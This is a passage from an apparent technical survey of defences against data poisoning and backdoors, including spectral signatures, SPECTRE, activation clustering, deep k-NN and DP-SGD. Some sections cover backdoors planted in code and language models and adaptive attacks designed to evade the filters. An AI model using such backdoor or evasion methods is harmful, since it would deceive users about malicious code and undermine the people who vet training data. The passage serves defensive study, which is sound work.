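Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to clean features varying far more in some directions than in others. The direction that separates the poisons from the clean data is often one in which clean features vary little. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisons make up 5% of the class and lie 11 units from the clean mean in the second direction. The variance is 100 in the first direction and about 6.7 in the second, where the poisons contribute 5.7. Spectral signatures uses the first direction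 because its variance is larger, so it misses the poisons.

SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the features, or rescaling them so that the clean data varies equally in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 6.7, so the second direction now has the larger variance. However, the defender has to know how the clean data varies without knowing which data is clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would rescale the 6.7 to 1 as well, and the poisons' contribution would no longer be visible.

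SPECTRE whitens the features using a robust estimate of their covariance. The estimator repeatedly discards points too extreme to fit a bell-shaped distribution and computes the covariance from the rest. It needs many more images than features, but the network has 4,096 features for about 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE first reduces the features to a smaller number of directions, which it chooses automatically. With 250 single-pixel poisons, SPECTRE removed 249. The same procedure removed 203 with the ordinary covariance and 131 without whitening.

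The scoring rule is also new. Write $\tilde h_i$ for the whitened features of image i, $\tilde\Sigma$ for their covariance and I for the identity matrix. The score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right).$$

The matrix Q gives more weight to directions where the whitened data still varies more than it should. At α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is proportional to the squared length of the feature vector. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction, as in the original filter. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. A large group of poisons can spread over several directions, so scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of 500 single-pixel poisons in place, while α = 4 removed them all.

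SPECTRE also computes the average score in each class and filters only the class with the highest, rather than trimming every class. In the main experiments, this rule picked the right class for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time without a defence. With m = 250, the defender loses 375 images instead of 3,750. The defender still has to guess m, though the number of poisons SPECTRE catches changes little once it has removed at least m images.

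When Hayase and colleagues tried other pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed only one of 125 three-pixel poisons that disguised dogs as cats, and the backdoor still worked 67% of the time. They suspect that the network had already merged poisons and clean images in a layer before the one they examined. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, in a simplified setting, that a defence built on SPECTRE's filter prevents the model from learning a backdoor.

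### Tests against more attacks

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* also tests both filters against a wider range of backdoors, with three runs each and only as many poisoned samples as each attack needed. The table shows how many attacks each filter reduced to less than 20% success.

| Dataset | Filter | Attacks stopped | Clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
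| CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 5 of 11 | 4–48% |
| CIFAR-10 | SPECTRE | 11 of 11 | 2–23% |
| Traffic signs | Spectral signatures | 6 of 9 | 18–50% |
| Traffic signs | SPECTRE | 4 of 9 | 3–10% |

SPECTRE is clearly better on CIFAR-10 but not on traffic signs, where it found none of the poisons in four of the nine attacks. One possible reason is that it sometimes filtered the wrong class, which would leave every poison in place. The original filter stopped more attacks on traffic signs, but it also flagged up to half of the clean data.

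Three of the backdoors are adaptive attacks, designed to keep poisons close to clean data in feature space. The attacker also adds the trigger to extra images but leaves their labels correct. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the attacker's label, so the network is less likely to amplify it. Against one such attack on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found 1.1% of the poisons, and the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time. SPECTRE found 78% of the poisons and cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.1%.

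Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, including Mądry, later criticised such filters more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the trained network then tended to classify other things as cats when hats were added to them. A defender who sees only the training set cannot tell whether an attacker added the hats or some cats simply wear them. Networks also learn triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image can make a network trained on ImageNet classify the image as a tennis ball. Filters like spectral signatures and SPECTRE rely on poisons separating from clean data in feature space, and an attacker who knows this can try to prevent that separation.

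### Code and language models

Researchers have also used spectral signatures on models that read text and code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied how to tune the filter for CodeBERT and CodeT5 models that write short summaries of Python functions. Poisoned examples trained the models to describe any function containing a trigger as one that safely loads something from disk, which an attacker could use to make malicious code look harmless.

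The study covers three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code that does nothing, similar code that varies between examples, and variable names that the attacker adapts to each function. Each was tested with poison budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the attack succeeded in all nine scenarios when there was no defence. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings of the filter in each scenario, varying the model that supplied the features, the share of data removed, and the number of top singular vectors, k, used in the score. Earlier work on code usually set k to 10 and removed 1.5 times the true number of poisons.

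In five scenarios, other settings reduced attack success by an average of 50 percentage points more than the usual settings did. (Le and colleagues report an average of 41.67 points because they include a sixth scenario, in which the usual settings had already reduced success to zero.) The largest gain was against the varying code trigger at a 5% budget, where success fell from 100% to 4%. At a 10% budget, the best setting against the same trigger still left success at 99%.

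A defender could not simply copy this procedure, because Le and colleagues chose the best setting for each scenario after measuring how often the trigger still worked, which requires knowing the trigger. They did find one pattern a defender could use. At a 1% budget, poison success averaged 11% with k of 10 or more, compared with 98% with k of 3 or less. At 5% and 10%, it averaged between 76% and 92% whatever the value of k. The lemma suggests that larger groups of poisons should be easier to find, but a filter that removes 95% of the poisons leaves ten times as many at a 10% budget as at 1%.

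The share of poisons removed was a poor predictor of whether the defence had worked (rank correlation 0.31), while the share of clean examples in the remaining data was a better one (0.76). This may explain why results for triggers that adapt to each function seem to conflict. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced these triggers, reports that spectral signatures caught between 1% and 30% of the poisons that used them, compared with 89% to 95% of those with fixed triggers. Yet in the tests by Le and colleagues, the adaptive trigger was the easiest to defeat after filtering. Poisons that vary more are harder to find, but a model probably needs more of them to learn the backdoor.

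Le and colleagues also ran a small test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code. At a 1% budget, raising k from 10 to 50 halved poison success for two of the triggers, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. It made no difference for the fixed trigger, which still worked every time. All these figures are multiples of one eighth, so the test may have used very few examples.

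Two recent studies apply the score to data that has no classes in the usual sense. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applies it to the queries sent to a search system, scoring all of them together. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) uses it to clean the worked examples in a language model's prompt, using a dataset of social media posts about health. The filter flagged 873 of 50,285 examples, but this count is little evidence of how well it worked, because the rule was to flag roughly the top 2% whatever the data contained.

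*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for language models that scores each training example without comparing it with others, so the poisons do not need to form a distinct group. The method computes the gradient that each example would produce in the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values show whether the change it makes is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. Zhao and colleagues found that poisons produce more spread-out gradients, so they remove examples that score above an automatically set threshold.

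One test of the filter used Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the backdoor never worked after training on the remaining examples. On one dataset, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean, although accuracy hardly changed. All four attacks trained the model to add the same suspicious link to its answers, so the filter may be detecting the odd answers more than the triggers. An attack with ordinary-looking answers would be a harder test.

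## Filtering by activation clustering and deep k-NN

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE rank the examples in a class by how extreme their features are. Activation clustering instead splits each class into two groups in feature space and checks whether one of them consists of poisons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) designed this method for backdoors whose poisons carry wrong labels. Deep k-NN compares each example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. Peri and colleagues designed it for clean-label attacks on a single target.

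### How activation clustering works

Like spectral signatures, activation clustering relies on poisons and clean images producing different activations even when the network gives them the same label. If the poisons are images of stop signs with a sticky note, mislabelled as "speed limit", the network responds to the features of a stop sign together with the note, not to those of a speed-limit sign. Chen and colleagues therefore expected the poisons to form a separate cluster in the activations of the last hidden layer.

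As with spectral signatures, the defender needs no trusted data and starts by training a network on the whole training set, poisons included. For each class, the filter then takes four steps:

1. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every example.
2. Reduce each example's activations to ten numbers, using independent component analysis.
3. Split the examples into two clusters with the algorithm 2-means.
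4. Test whether either cluster consists of poisons.

The second step reduces the number of dimensions because distances become less informative when there are hundreds or thousands of them. Independent component analysis finds directions along which the data's distribution is least bell-shaped. If a class contains a second group, its distribution has two humps or a long tail along the line between the groups. That may be why independent component analysis worked better for Chen and colleagues than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Six, ten and fourteen components gave roughly equal results.

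In the third step, 2-means looks for the two clusters, C₁ and C₂, that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\ \sum_{i\in C_j}\|a_i-\mu_j\|^2,$$

where a_i is the reduced activation vector of example i and μ_j is the average of cluster j. The algorithm starts with two guesses for the averages, assigns each example to the nearer one, recomputes the averages and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

Separating the poisons from the clean images lowers the average squared distance by ρ(1−ρ)d², where d is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The poisons add the same quantity to the variance in the lemma behind spectral signatures. But 2-means could also cut the clean images in half. If these are normally distributed with standard deviation s along their most variable direction, cutting them in half lowers the average squared distance by about 0.64s². 2-means separates out the poisons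 only if doing so gives the larger reduction, which requires d to be at least about 2.7s when ρ is 10% and about 8s when ρ is 1%. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) likewise describes activation clustering as weak when the poisoned fraction is very small.

### Testing whether a cluster is poisoned

Clustering with 2-means splits every class into two clusters, even if the class contains no poisons, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

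Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster. The score is the number of examples that receive their own label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. A score below 1 means the cluster is probably poisoned, though the defender can choose another threshold. In one test, the attacker had labelled 9s as 0s. The new network classified 90% of the excluded cluster as 9s and 1% as 0s, for a score of 0.01. The most common other label also shows which class the poisons came from.

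This test depends on the poisons being mislabelled. If they are correctly labelled, a network not trained on them will usually still give them that label, and the cluster will look clean.

The second test compares cluster sizes and needs no retraining. The defender decides on the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly poison. A cluster smaller than that share counts as poisoned.

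The third test is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each example, let u be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and w its average distance to the other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$\frac{w-u}{\max(u,w)},$$

and the score is the average over the class. It approaches 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and 0 when they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller cluster counts as poisoned. A defender with some trusted data can measure what clean classes score and set a better threshold.

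Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, in both poisoned and clean versions.

| Test | Result for poisoned classes | Result for clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only the reclassification score leaves a wide gap between clean and poisoned classes, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for that reason. Clean classes often split roughly in half, but two split 70/30, and one class's poison cluster was almost as large as the smaller cluster in those two. The silhouette scores of clean and poisoned classes overlap, and a threshold of 0.12 would flag none of the clean classes but miss two of the ten poisoned ones.

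A person can also inspect the clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest viewing a mosaic or an average of each cluster, and for text, a list of its main topics. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes IBM's open-source version of the filter, which can compare the clusters by size, distance from each other and how tightly packed they are.

### Results on digits, signs and reviews

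The first dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in a corner of some images and labelled each of these images as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering put 99.97% of the images in the right group. Results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%.

This result depends on clustering the network's activations. When Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels instead, accuracy was only 58.6% with 10% of the images poisoned. A filter that flagged nothing would have scored 90%. At 33% poisoning, accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8%, still well below the accuracy on activations.

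On the LISA traffic signs, the filter perfectly separated poisoned images from clean ones at 15% and 33% poisoning. Chen and colleagues did not test it at 10% or less because the backdoor did not work with so few poisoned images. The third dataset was film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They added the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the filter again separated the two groups perfectly, and the signature appeared among the main topics of the smaller cluster.

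A varied class might split along its natural differences instead. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned the warning signs, which include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, with stop and speed-limit signs. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in every such test. They suggest that the network must distinguish a 4 from a 7 to classify them correctly, but need not distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both carry the same label. The poisons therefore stay close to their original class and well apart from the clean images that share their label.

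After finding the poisoned images, the defender can relabel them with their original class and continue training, rather than delete them and start again. On MNIST with 33% poisoning, this took 14 passes over the relabelled images, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. For each digit, the error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered test images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

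### Where activation clustering fails

These first experiments used simple datasets, visible triggers, wrong labels and poisoned fractions of about 10% or more. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested the method on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, using a white square as the trigger. This version used principal component analysis and flagged the smaller cluster if it held at most 35% of its class. The figures are averages over five training runs.

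| Dataset | Poison budget | Poisoned fraction of the target class | Poisons flagged | Backdoor success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 92% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 97% |

In the last row, the attacker relabelled 5,000 images and added them to a class that already had 5,000. The filter flagged nothing in any of the five runs, probably because neither cluster fell under the 35% limit. Raising the limit to 50% would not help, since the filter would then count the smaller cluster of every clean class as poisoned.

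Spectral signatures also did barely better than chance in this case, and Tamang does not explain why. A likely reason is that the class average lies halfway between two equal groups. The method scores each image by its squared distance from that average, so poisons and clean images score about the same.

The size test can also raise false alarms. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the filter flagged nothing in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in the other two. Tamang has no explanation for this either. The counts would fit an uneven split of a single clean class, since they are 34.6% and 30.0% of a 5,000-image class, both just under the limit. Chen and colleagues had already found that clean classes can split 70/30.

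Combining the two filters involves a similar trade-off. Tamang tried treating an example as suspicious only if both filters flagged it. In one run on the X-rays, clustering alone found all 235 poisons with no false alarms, while the combined rule found only 145. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a defence for federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It treats an example as suspicious if either filter flags it, which catches more poisons but also includes both filters' false alarms.

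Some triggers produce no clear second group. Guo and colleagues report that 2-means does not separate the poisons well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this poor separation as a problem in many cases.

An attacker can also prevent the group from forming. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this without control over the training process, but *Demon in the Variant* (2019) presents an attack that needs only poisoned data. The attack adds correctly labelled images that carry the trigger, as the adaptive attacks on spectral signatures do. The trigger then works only on images of one class, and the poisons' features are less distinctive. In tests on traffic signs, the silhouette score no longer distinguished the poisoned class from the clean ones.

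High silhouette scores can also occur without an attack. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied triggers that did not come from poisoning. They measured silhouette scores for sets of ImageNet images with and without such triggers. The two ranges overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than sets that contained triggered images. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a planted backdoor. Because nobody planted these triggers, the results are of little use for estimating how often the score misses planted backdoors.

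Clean-label backdoors are a harder case in principle, because the poisons and the clean images come from the same class, so the network can associate the poisons only with the trigger and not with a second class. When Han and colleagues tested activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors, it stopped one and had almost no effect on the other three.

### How deep k-NN works

Feature collision and convex polytope attacks place poisoned frog images among the airplanes in feature space, or around one particular airplane. Most of the poisons' neighbours should therefore be airplanes, even if the poisons don't form a cluster within the frog class.

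Deep k-NN checks this for every training example. It measures the ordinary straight-line distance between features from the last layer before the output, and finds the k nearest training examples. The filter keeps an example if its label is the most common one among these neighbours, or ties for it, and removes it otherwise. In symbols, with $S_k(x_i)$ for the k nearest neighbours of $x_i$, it keeps $x_i$ if

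$$y_i\in\operatorname{mode}\{\,y_j : x_j\in S_k(x_i)\,\}.$$

The main choice in deep k-NN is k, the number of neighbours whose labels are compared with each example's. If k is too small, a tight group of poisons can be one another's nearest neighbours, which makes their shared label look normal. Peri and colleagues recommend a k of more than 2m, where m is the number of poisons. At most m of the k neighbours can be poisons, so if all the others belong to the target's class, there are at least k − m of them. They are certain to outnumber the poisons exactly when k is greater than 2m.

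Suppose a training set has ten airplanes, ten clean frogs and three poisoned frogs. The poisons are close together among the airplanes, far from the clean frogs. For different values of k, the table counts the neighbours of one poison and of the airplane nearest the poisons. That airplane's three closest neighbours are the poisons.

| k | Neighbours of the poison | Result | Neighbours of the airplane | Result |
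|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 frogs, 1 airplane | Kept | 3 frogs, 0 airplanes | Removed |
| 5 | 2 frogs, 3 airplanes | Removed | 3 frogs, 2 airplanes | Removed |
| 7 | 2 frogs, 5 airplanes | Removed | 3 frogs, 4 airplanes | Kept |
| 19 | 9 frogs, 10 airplanes | Removed | 10 frogs, 9 airplanes | Removed |

At k = 3, the filter keeps the poison and wrongly removes the airplane. At k = 5, it catches the poison but still removes the airplane. The rule requires more than 2 × 3 = 6 neighbours, and both results are correct from k = 7 to k = 18. At k = 19, the neighbourhood extends past the airplanes to include clean frogs, and the filter removes every airplane in the training set.

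The rule can fail when the other neighbours belong to several classes. With k above 2m, the poisons cannot make up most of a neighbourhood, but their label can still be the most common. Peri and colleagues found that this rarely matters, because neighbourhoods usually contain only two classes. The rule also assumes that the poisons lie among the target's class and that no clean frogs are nearby.

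### Choosing k without knowing the number of poisons

A defender does not know m but knows how many examples each class has. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. This satisfies the rule as long as the number of poisons is less than half the size of that class.

This advice comes from tests of convex polytope attacks on eight network architectures, with five poisons and 50 images per class. The share of attacks stopped began to level off at around k = 10, or 2m, and reached 100% on all eight architectures once k exceeded 50. Larger values still stopped the attacks but removed more clean images. Clean accuracy fell slightly when k was more than twice the class size, and sharply when it was more than four times the class size.

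The filter can fail when classes differ in size. If most classes have 50 images but the target's class has only ten, a poison's neighbourhood soon runs out of images from the target's class and fills with images from other classes. In the experiments, the filter began to miss attacks when the target's class was less than about 70% of the size of the others.

The remedy is to copy the examples in each small class until it matches the largest in size. Each example in a class of ten would appear five times. The copies add no information, but they give the class as many potential neighbours as the others. With this change, the filter stopped nearly every attack, however small the target's class was. Clean accuracy also rose, by 8% when the class was smallest.

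### Results against feature collision and convex polytope

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, using 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons and 102 sets of five convex-polytope poisons. They retrained the victim model on the whole training set in the feature-collision tests and fine-tuned it on 500 images in the convex-polytope tests.

The table compares deep k-NN with a simpler filter that removes the images farthest from the average of their class in feature space.

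| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 74.6% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class average | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% | 93.4% |

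Both values of k equal the class size. Distance from the class average works almost as well against convex polytope, though it removes about twice as many clean images. It finds only half of the poisons in the feature collision test. It removed a fixed 1% of the images in that test, so a higher limit might have caught more poisons while also removing more clean images.

### The need for a clean feature extractor

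These results depend on having a network trained only on clean data, which favours the defence. In both experiments, Peri and colleagues first trained such a network, then used its features to filter the poisoned data, and fine-tuned it on what remained. The poisons had therefore not influenced the feature space used for filtering, and the attacker had built them to look like the target in feature spaces of this kind.

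A defender who trains from scratch on scraped data has no such feature space. Shafahi and colleagues found that training every layer on the poisoned frogs can move their features back towards those of the other frogs. A poison's neighbours would then also be frogs, so deep k-NN would keep it. The defender could use a network trained on a different, trusted dataset, but its features would have to separate the classes well enough for neighbours to share a label.

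Activation clustering, by contrast, needs a network that has trained on the poisons, because a network that has not learned the trigger does not associate it with the attacker's target label.

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their filter exploits the way features cluster in these two attacks and may work less well without that clustering. They present the filter as a strong baseline that attackers should try to beat. Gradient matching does not need its poisons to lie among the target's class or form a separate group, which are the patterns the two filters detect.

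Han and colleagues found that the filter has a weakness even against the kind of attack it was built for. They tested it on feature collision and on bullseye polytope, a later version of convex polytope that places the target near the centre of the poisons. They used 500 poisons and a k of 5,000, far more than 2m. The table shows the average number of poisons the filter removed over 20 cases.

| Pixel bound | Feature-collision poisons removed | Bullseye-polytope poisons removed |
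|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 of 500 | 65 of 500 |
| 16 | 85 of 500 | 176 of 500 |
| 22 | 115 of 500 | 219 of 500 |

The filter also removed about 187 clean images in every row, or 0.4% of the training set. It caught more poisons as the pixel bound rose, probably because larger changes let the attacker move an image deeper into another class. Peri and colleagues had overlaid a faint copy of the target on each of their feature-collision poisons, which already brought them closer to the target. Under a tighter pixel bound, many poisons may stay close enough to their own class to pass the filter.

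Yet the attacks succeeded at most 20% of the time after filtering, compared with at least 95% for bullseye polytope without a defence. The poisons that moved farthest are the easiest to catch and may also contribute most to an attack's success, in which case the ones the filter misses would matter less.

### Code and malware

Filters that work on image classes do not transfer easily to models that generate text or code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested activation clustering on three language models that write Python code from a description: CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. The attack used no trigger. It replaced safe code in the training set with insecure code that did the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged.

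Improta trained the models on about 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned, and tried four combinations of dimension reduction and clustering. Improta scored each combination by F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and has a maximum of 1. The best results, at 20% poisoning, were 0.40 for AST-T5 and 0.34 for CodeT5+, compared with 0.33 for flagging every example.

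On clean data, one combination wrongly flagged about 61% of the examples for CodeT5+, while another flagged about 1%. The original size test could never flag 61%, because it flags only the smaller cluster. A more careful test might therefore have avoided the worst false alarms, but it would not have helped find the poisons. An ordinary code scanner that searches for known security flaws did better, with an F1 score of 0.40 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 20%. The scanner can work without any trace of the attack in the model, as long as the code contains a recognisable flaw.

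The lack of a trigger is probably only part of the problem. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that activation clustering and spectral signatures often have limited effect on code models, including against backdoors, which do have triggers. Chen and colleagues' film reviews were an easier case because the classifier had only two labels and the trigger was one fixed, unusual word.

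Deep k-NN has had mixed results outside image classification. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) reports tests on Android malware detectors, using attacks that cause apps to be mislabelled. Against a denial-of-service attack, the filter helped a linear classifier and a neural network but not the other types of model. It also made a random forest detect much less malware, even when the training data contained no poisons. Against a second kind of attack, the filter did not help the linear classifier, and the attack succeeded more often against the neural network with the filter than without.

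## Limiting each example's influence with differentially private SGD

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and deep k-NN work only if poisons differ from clean data in a way the defender has anticipated. Differentially private training instead limits how much any single example can change the model, so a few poisons cannot change it much, whatever they look like.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved a version of this argument in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the training algorithm and the distribution of the random noise, but not the noise values. An adaptive attack therefore cannot break the guarantee, which also holds for any kind of data and any attacker goal.

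### What differential privacy guarantees

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It aims to make training random enough that nobody examining the model can tell whether the dataset included a particular person's record.

Let M be a randomised training algorithm, let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible models. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

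$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

This means one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. In the luggage example, S could be all the models that let the attacker's bag through. Suppose 1% of training runs on clean data produce such a model. At ε = 1, one poisoned example can raise this to at most 2.7%, plus δ. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, so one poisoned example could raise the 1% to 100% without violating the guarantee.

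*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes δ as the probability that plain ε-differential privacy fails, and prefers it to be smaller than one divided by the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, researchers usually set δ to 0.00001.

Definitions of "differ in one example" vary. Abadi and colleagues define it as one training set containing an example that the other lacks. Altering an image then counts as two changes, because it removes the clean version and adds the poisoned one. Ma and colleagues count this as one change.

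### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD achieves this guarantee by changing how each training step uses the gradients. With N training examples, an average batch size of L, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ, a step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch by including each example with probability L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient, $g_i$, for each example in the batch.
3. Shorten every gradient longer than C to length C, without changing its direction:
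$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|g_i\|_2/C\right)}.$$
4. Sum the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by L, and move the parameters a short step in the opposite direction.

Clipping has to come before summing because otherwise one very long gradient could determine the direction of the sum. The table shows this for a network with two parameters, a batch of three examples and C = 5.

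| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image A | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) |
| Clean image B | (−1, 2) | 2.2 | (−1, 2) |
| Poison | (60, −80) | 100 | (3, −4) |
| Sum | (62, −74) | 96.5 | (5, 2) |

Without clipping, the average gradient is (20.7, −24.7), which points in almost the same direction as the poison's gradient. With clipping, it is (1.7, 0.7). The poison still has some effect, since the two clean gradients alone sum to (2, 6), but clipping prevents it from moving the sum by more than 5.

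If σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5, which is also the most that any one example can contribute. Noise of (−2, 4) would make the sum (3, 6) and the average (1, 2). The noisy sum is so close to the clean sum of (2, 6) that no one could tell from it whether the batch contained the poison.

In a batch this small, the noise also obscures the clean gradients. In a batch of thousands, the clean gradients have a much longer sum while the noise stays the same, so DP-SGD tends to work better with large batches. But every parameter receives its own noise, so in a network with a million parameters, the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as σC. This is one reason private training loses accuracy.

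The guarantee for the whole run depends on the number of steps, the share of the data in each batch, and σ. Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter bound on the combined effect of all the steps. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, their bound gives ε = 1.26, while the best earlier one gives 9.34 for the same training. ε is therefore only an upper limit on one example's influence.

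### A bound on the attacker

Ma and colleagues extend the guarantee from one changed example to m. They describe the attacker's goal by a "cost" that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to make it small. In a targeted attack, it could be the loss on the target with the attacker's label.

Write J(D) for the average cost over the noise when the model trains on clean data, and $J(D_m)$ for the average cost after the attacker has changed m examples. If δ = 0 and the cost is never negative, then

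$$J(D_m)\ \ge\ e^{-m\varepsilon}\,J(D).$$

With m = 1 and ε = 1, the factor is 0.37, so the attacker cannot reduce the average loss on the target, computed with the attacker's label, by more than 63%. If that loss averaged 2.0 on clean data, one poison could not bring the average below 0.74. A two-class model chooses the attacker's label when the loss is below 0.69, so the average would stay just above that threshold, although the loss in single training runs could still fall below it.

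The proof changes the examples one at a time. Each change can shrink the probability of any set of models, and therefore the average cost, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. To divide the average cost by ten, the attacker has to change at least three examples at ε = 1 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1. The bound falls exponentially with the number of changed examples, m, so at ε = 1 it is practically zero against hundreds of poisons.

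A second version, for costs that are never positive, can give a much tighter limit. If a successful attack costs −1 and a failed one costs 0, the attack's success rate is at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$ times its rate on clean data. In the luggage example, with one poison at ε = 1, this gives the limit of 2.7%, while the first version, with a cost of 1 for failure and 0 for success, gives a limit of 64%.

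DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise and has a δ above zero, which weakens the bound. The attacker may then be able to reduce the cost to zero by changing a limited number of examples. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a cost that starts at its maximum, the bound reaches zero at 13 changed examples.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to see how much of the theoretically possible damage an attacker can do in practice. They attacked simple linear models made private by adding noise to the training objective or to the finished model, not deep networks trained with DP-SGD. One model, with ε = 0.1, classified 310 orthopaedic patients as having a normal or an abnormal spine. Altering the data of at most 100 patients made the model more likely to classify ten chosen patients with abnormal spines as normal.

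As the theory predicts, the attacks worked better with more poisons or a larger ε, but they always fell short of the bound. Ma and colleagues suggest that better attacks may exist, or that the bound is loose because it ignores how each model learns. DP training may therefore stop some attacks that its guarantee does not cover, but only experiments can show which ones.

### Gradient shaping

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to use DP-SGD that does not depend on the privacy guarantee. The researchers poisoned Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean images during training.

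One test overlaid coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poisoned pictures' gradients were longer than the clean pictures' gradients and pointed against them, and both differences became clearer as the coat became more visible. Another test put a white square on some pictures and labelled them "coat". The poisoned and clean gradients differed at first, but the differences faded as the network learned the square.

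Hong and colleagues propose that a defence could weaken any attack by limiting the length of gradients and reducing differences in their direction, an approach they call gradient shaping. DP-SGD is an existing way to do this, since its clipping limits gradient length and its noise disturbs direction. Because the aim is not privacy, the defender can use much less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee would need.

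They measured these differences for only a few attacks and inferred them for others. Gradient matching, a later attack, does not need unusually long gradients. Borgnia and colleagues measured a poison success rate of 86% against DP-SGD with little noise.

#### Attacks on overall accuracy

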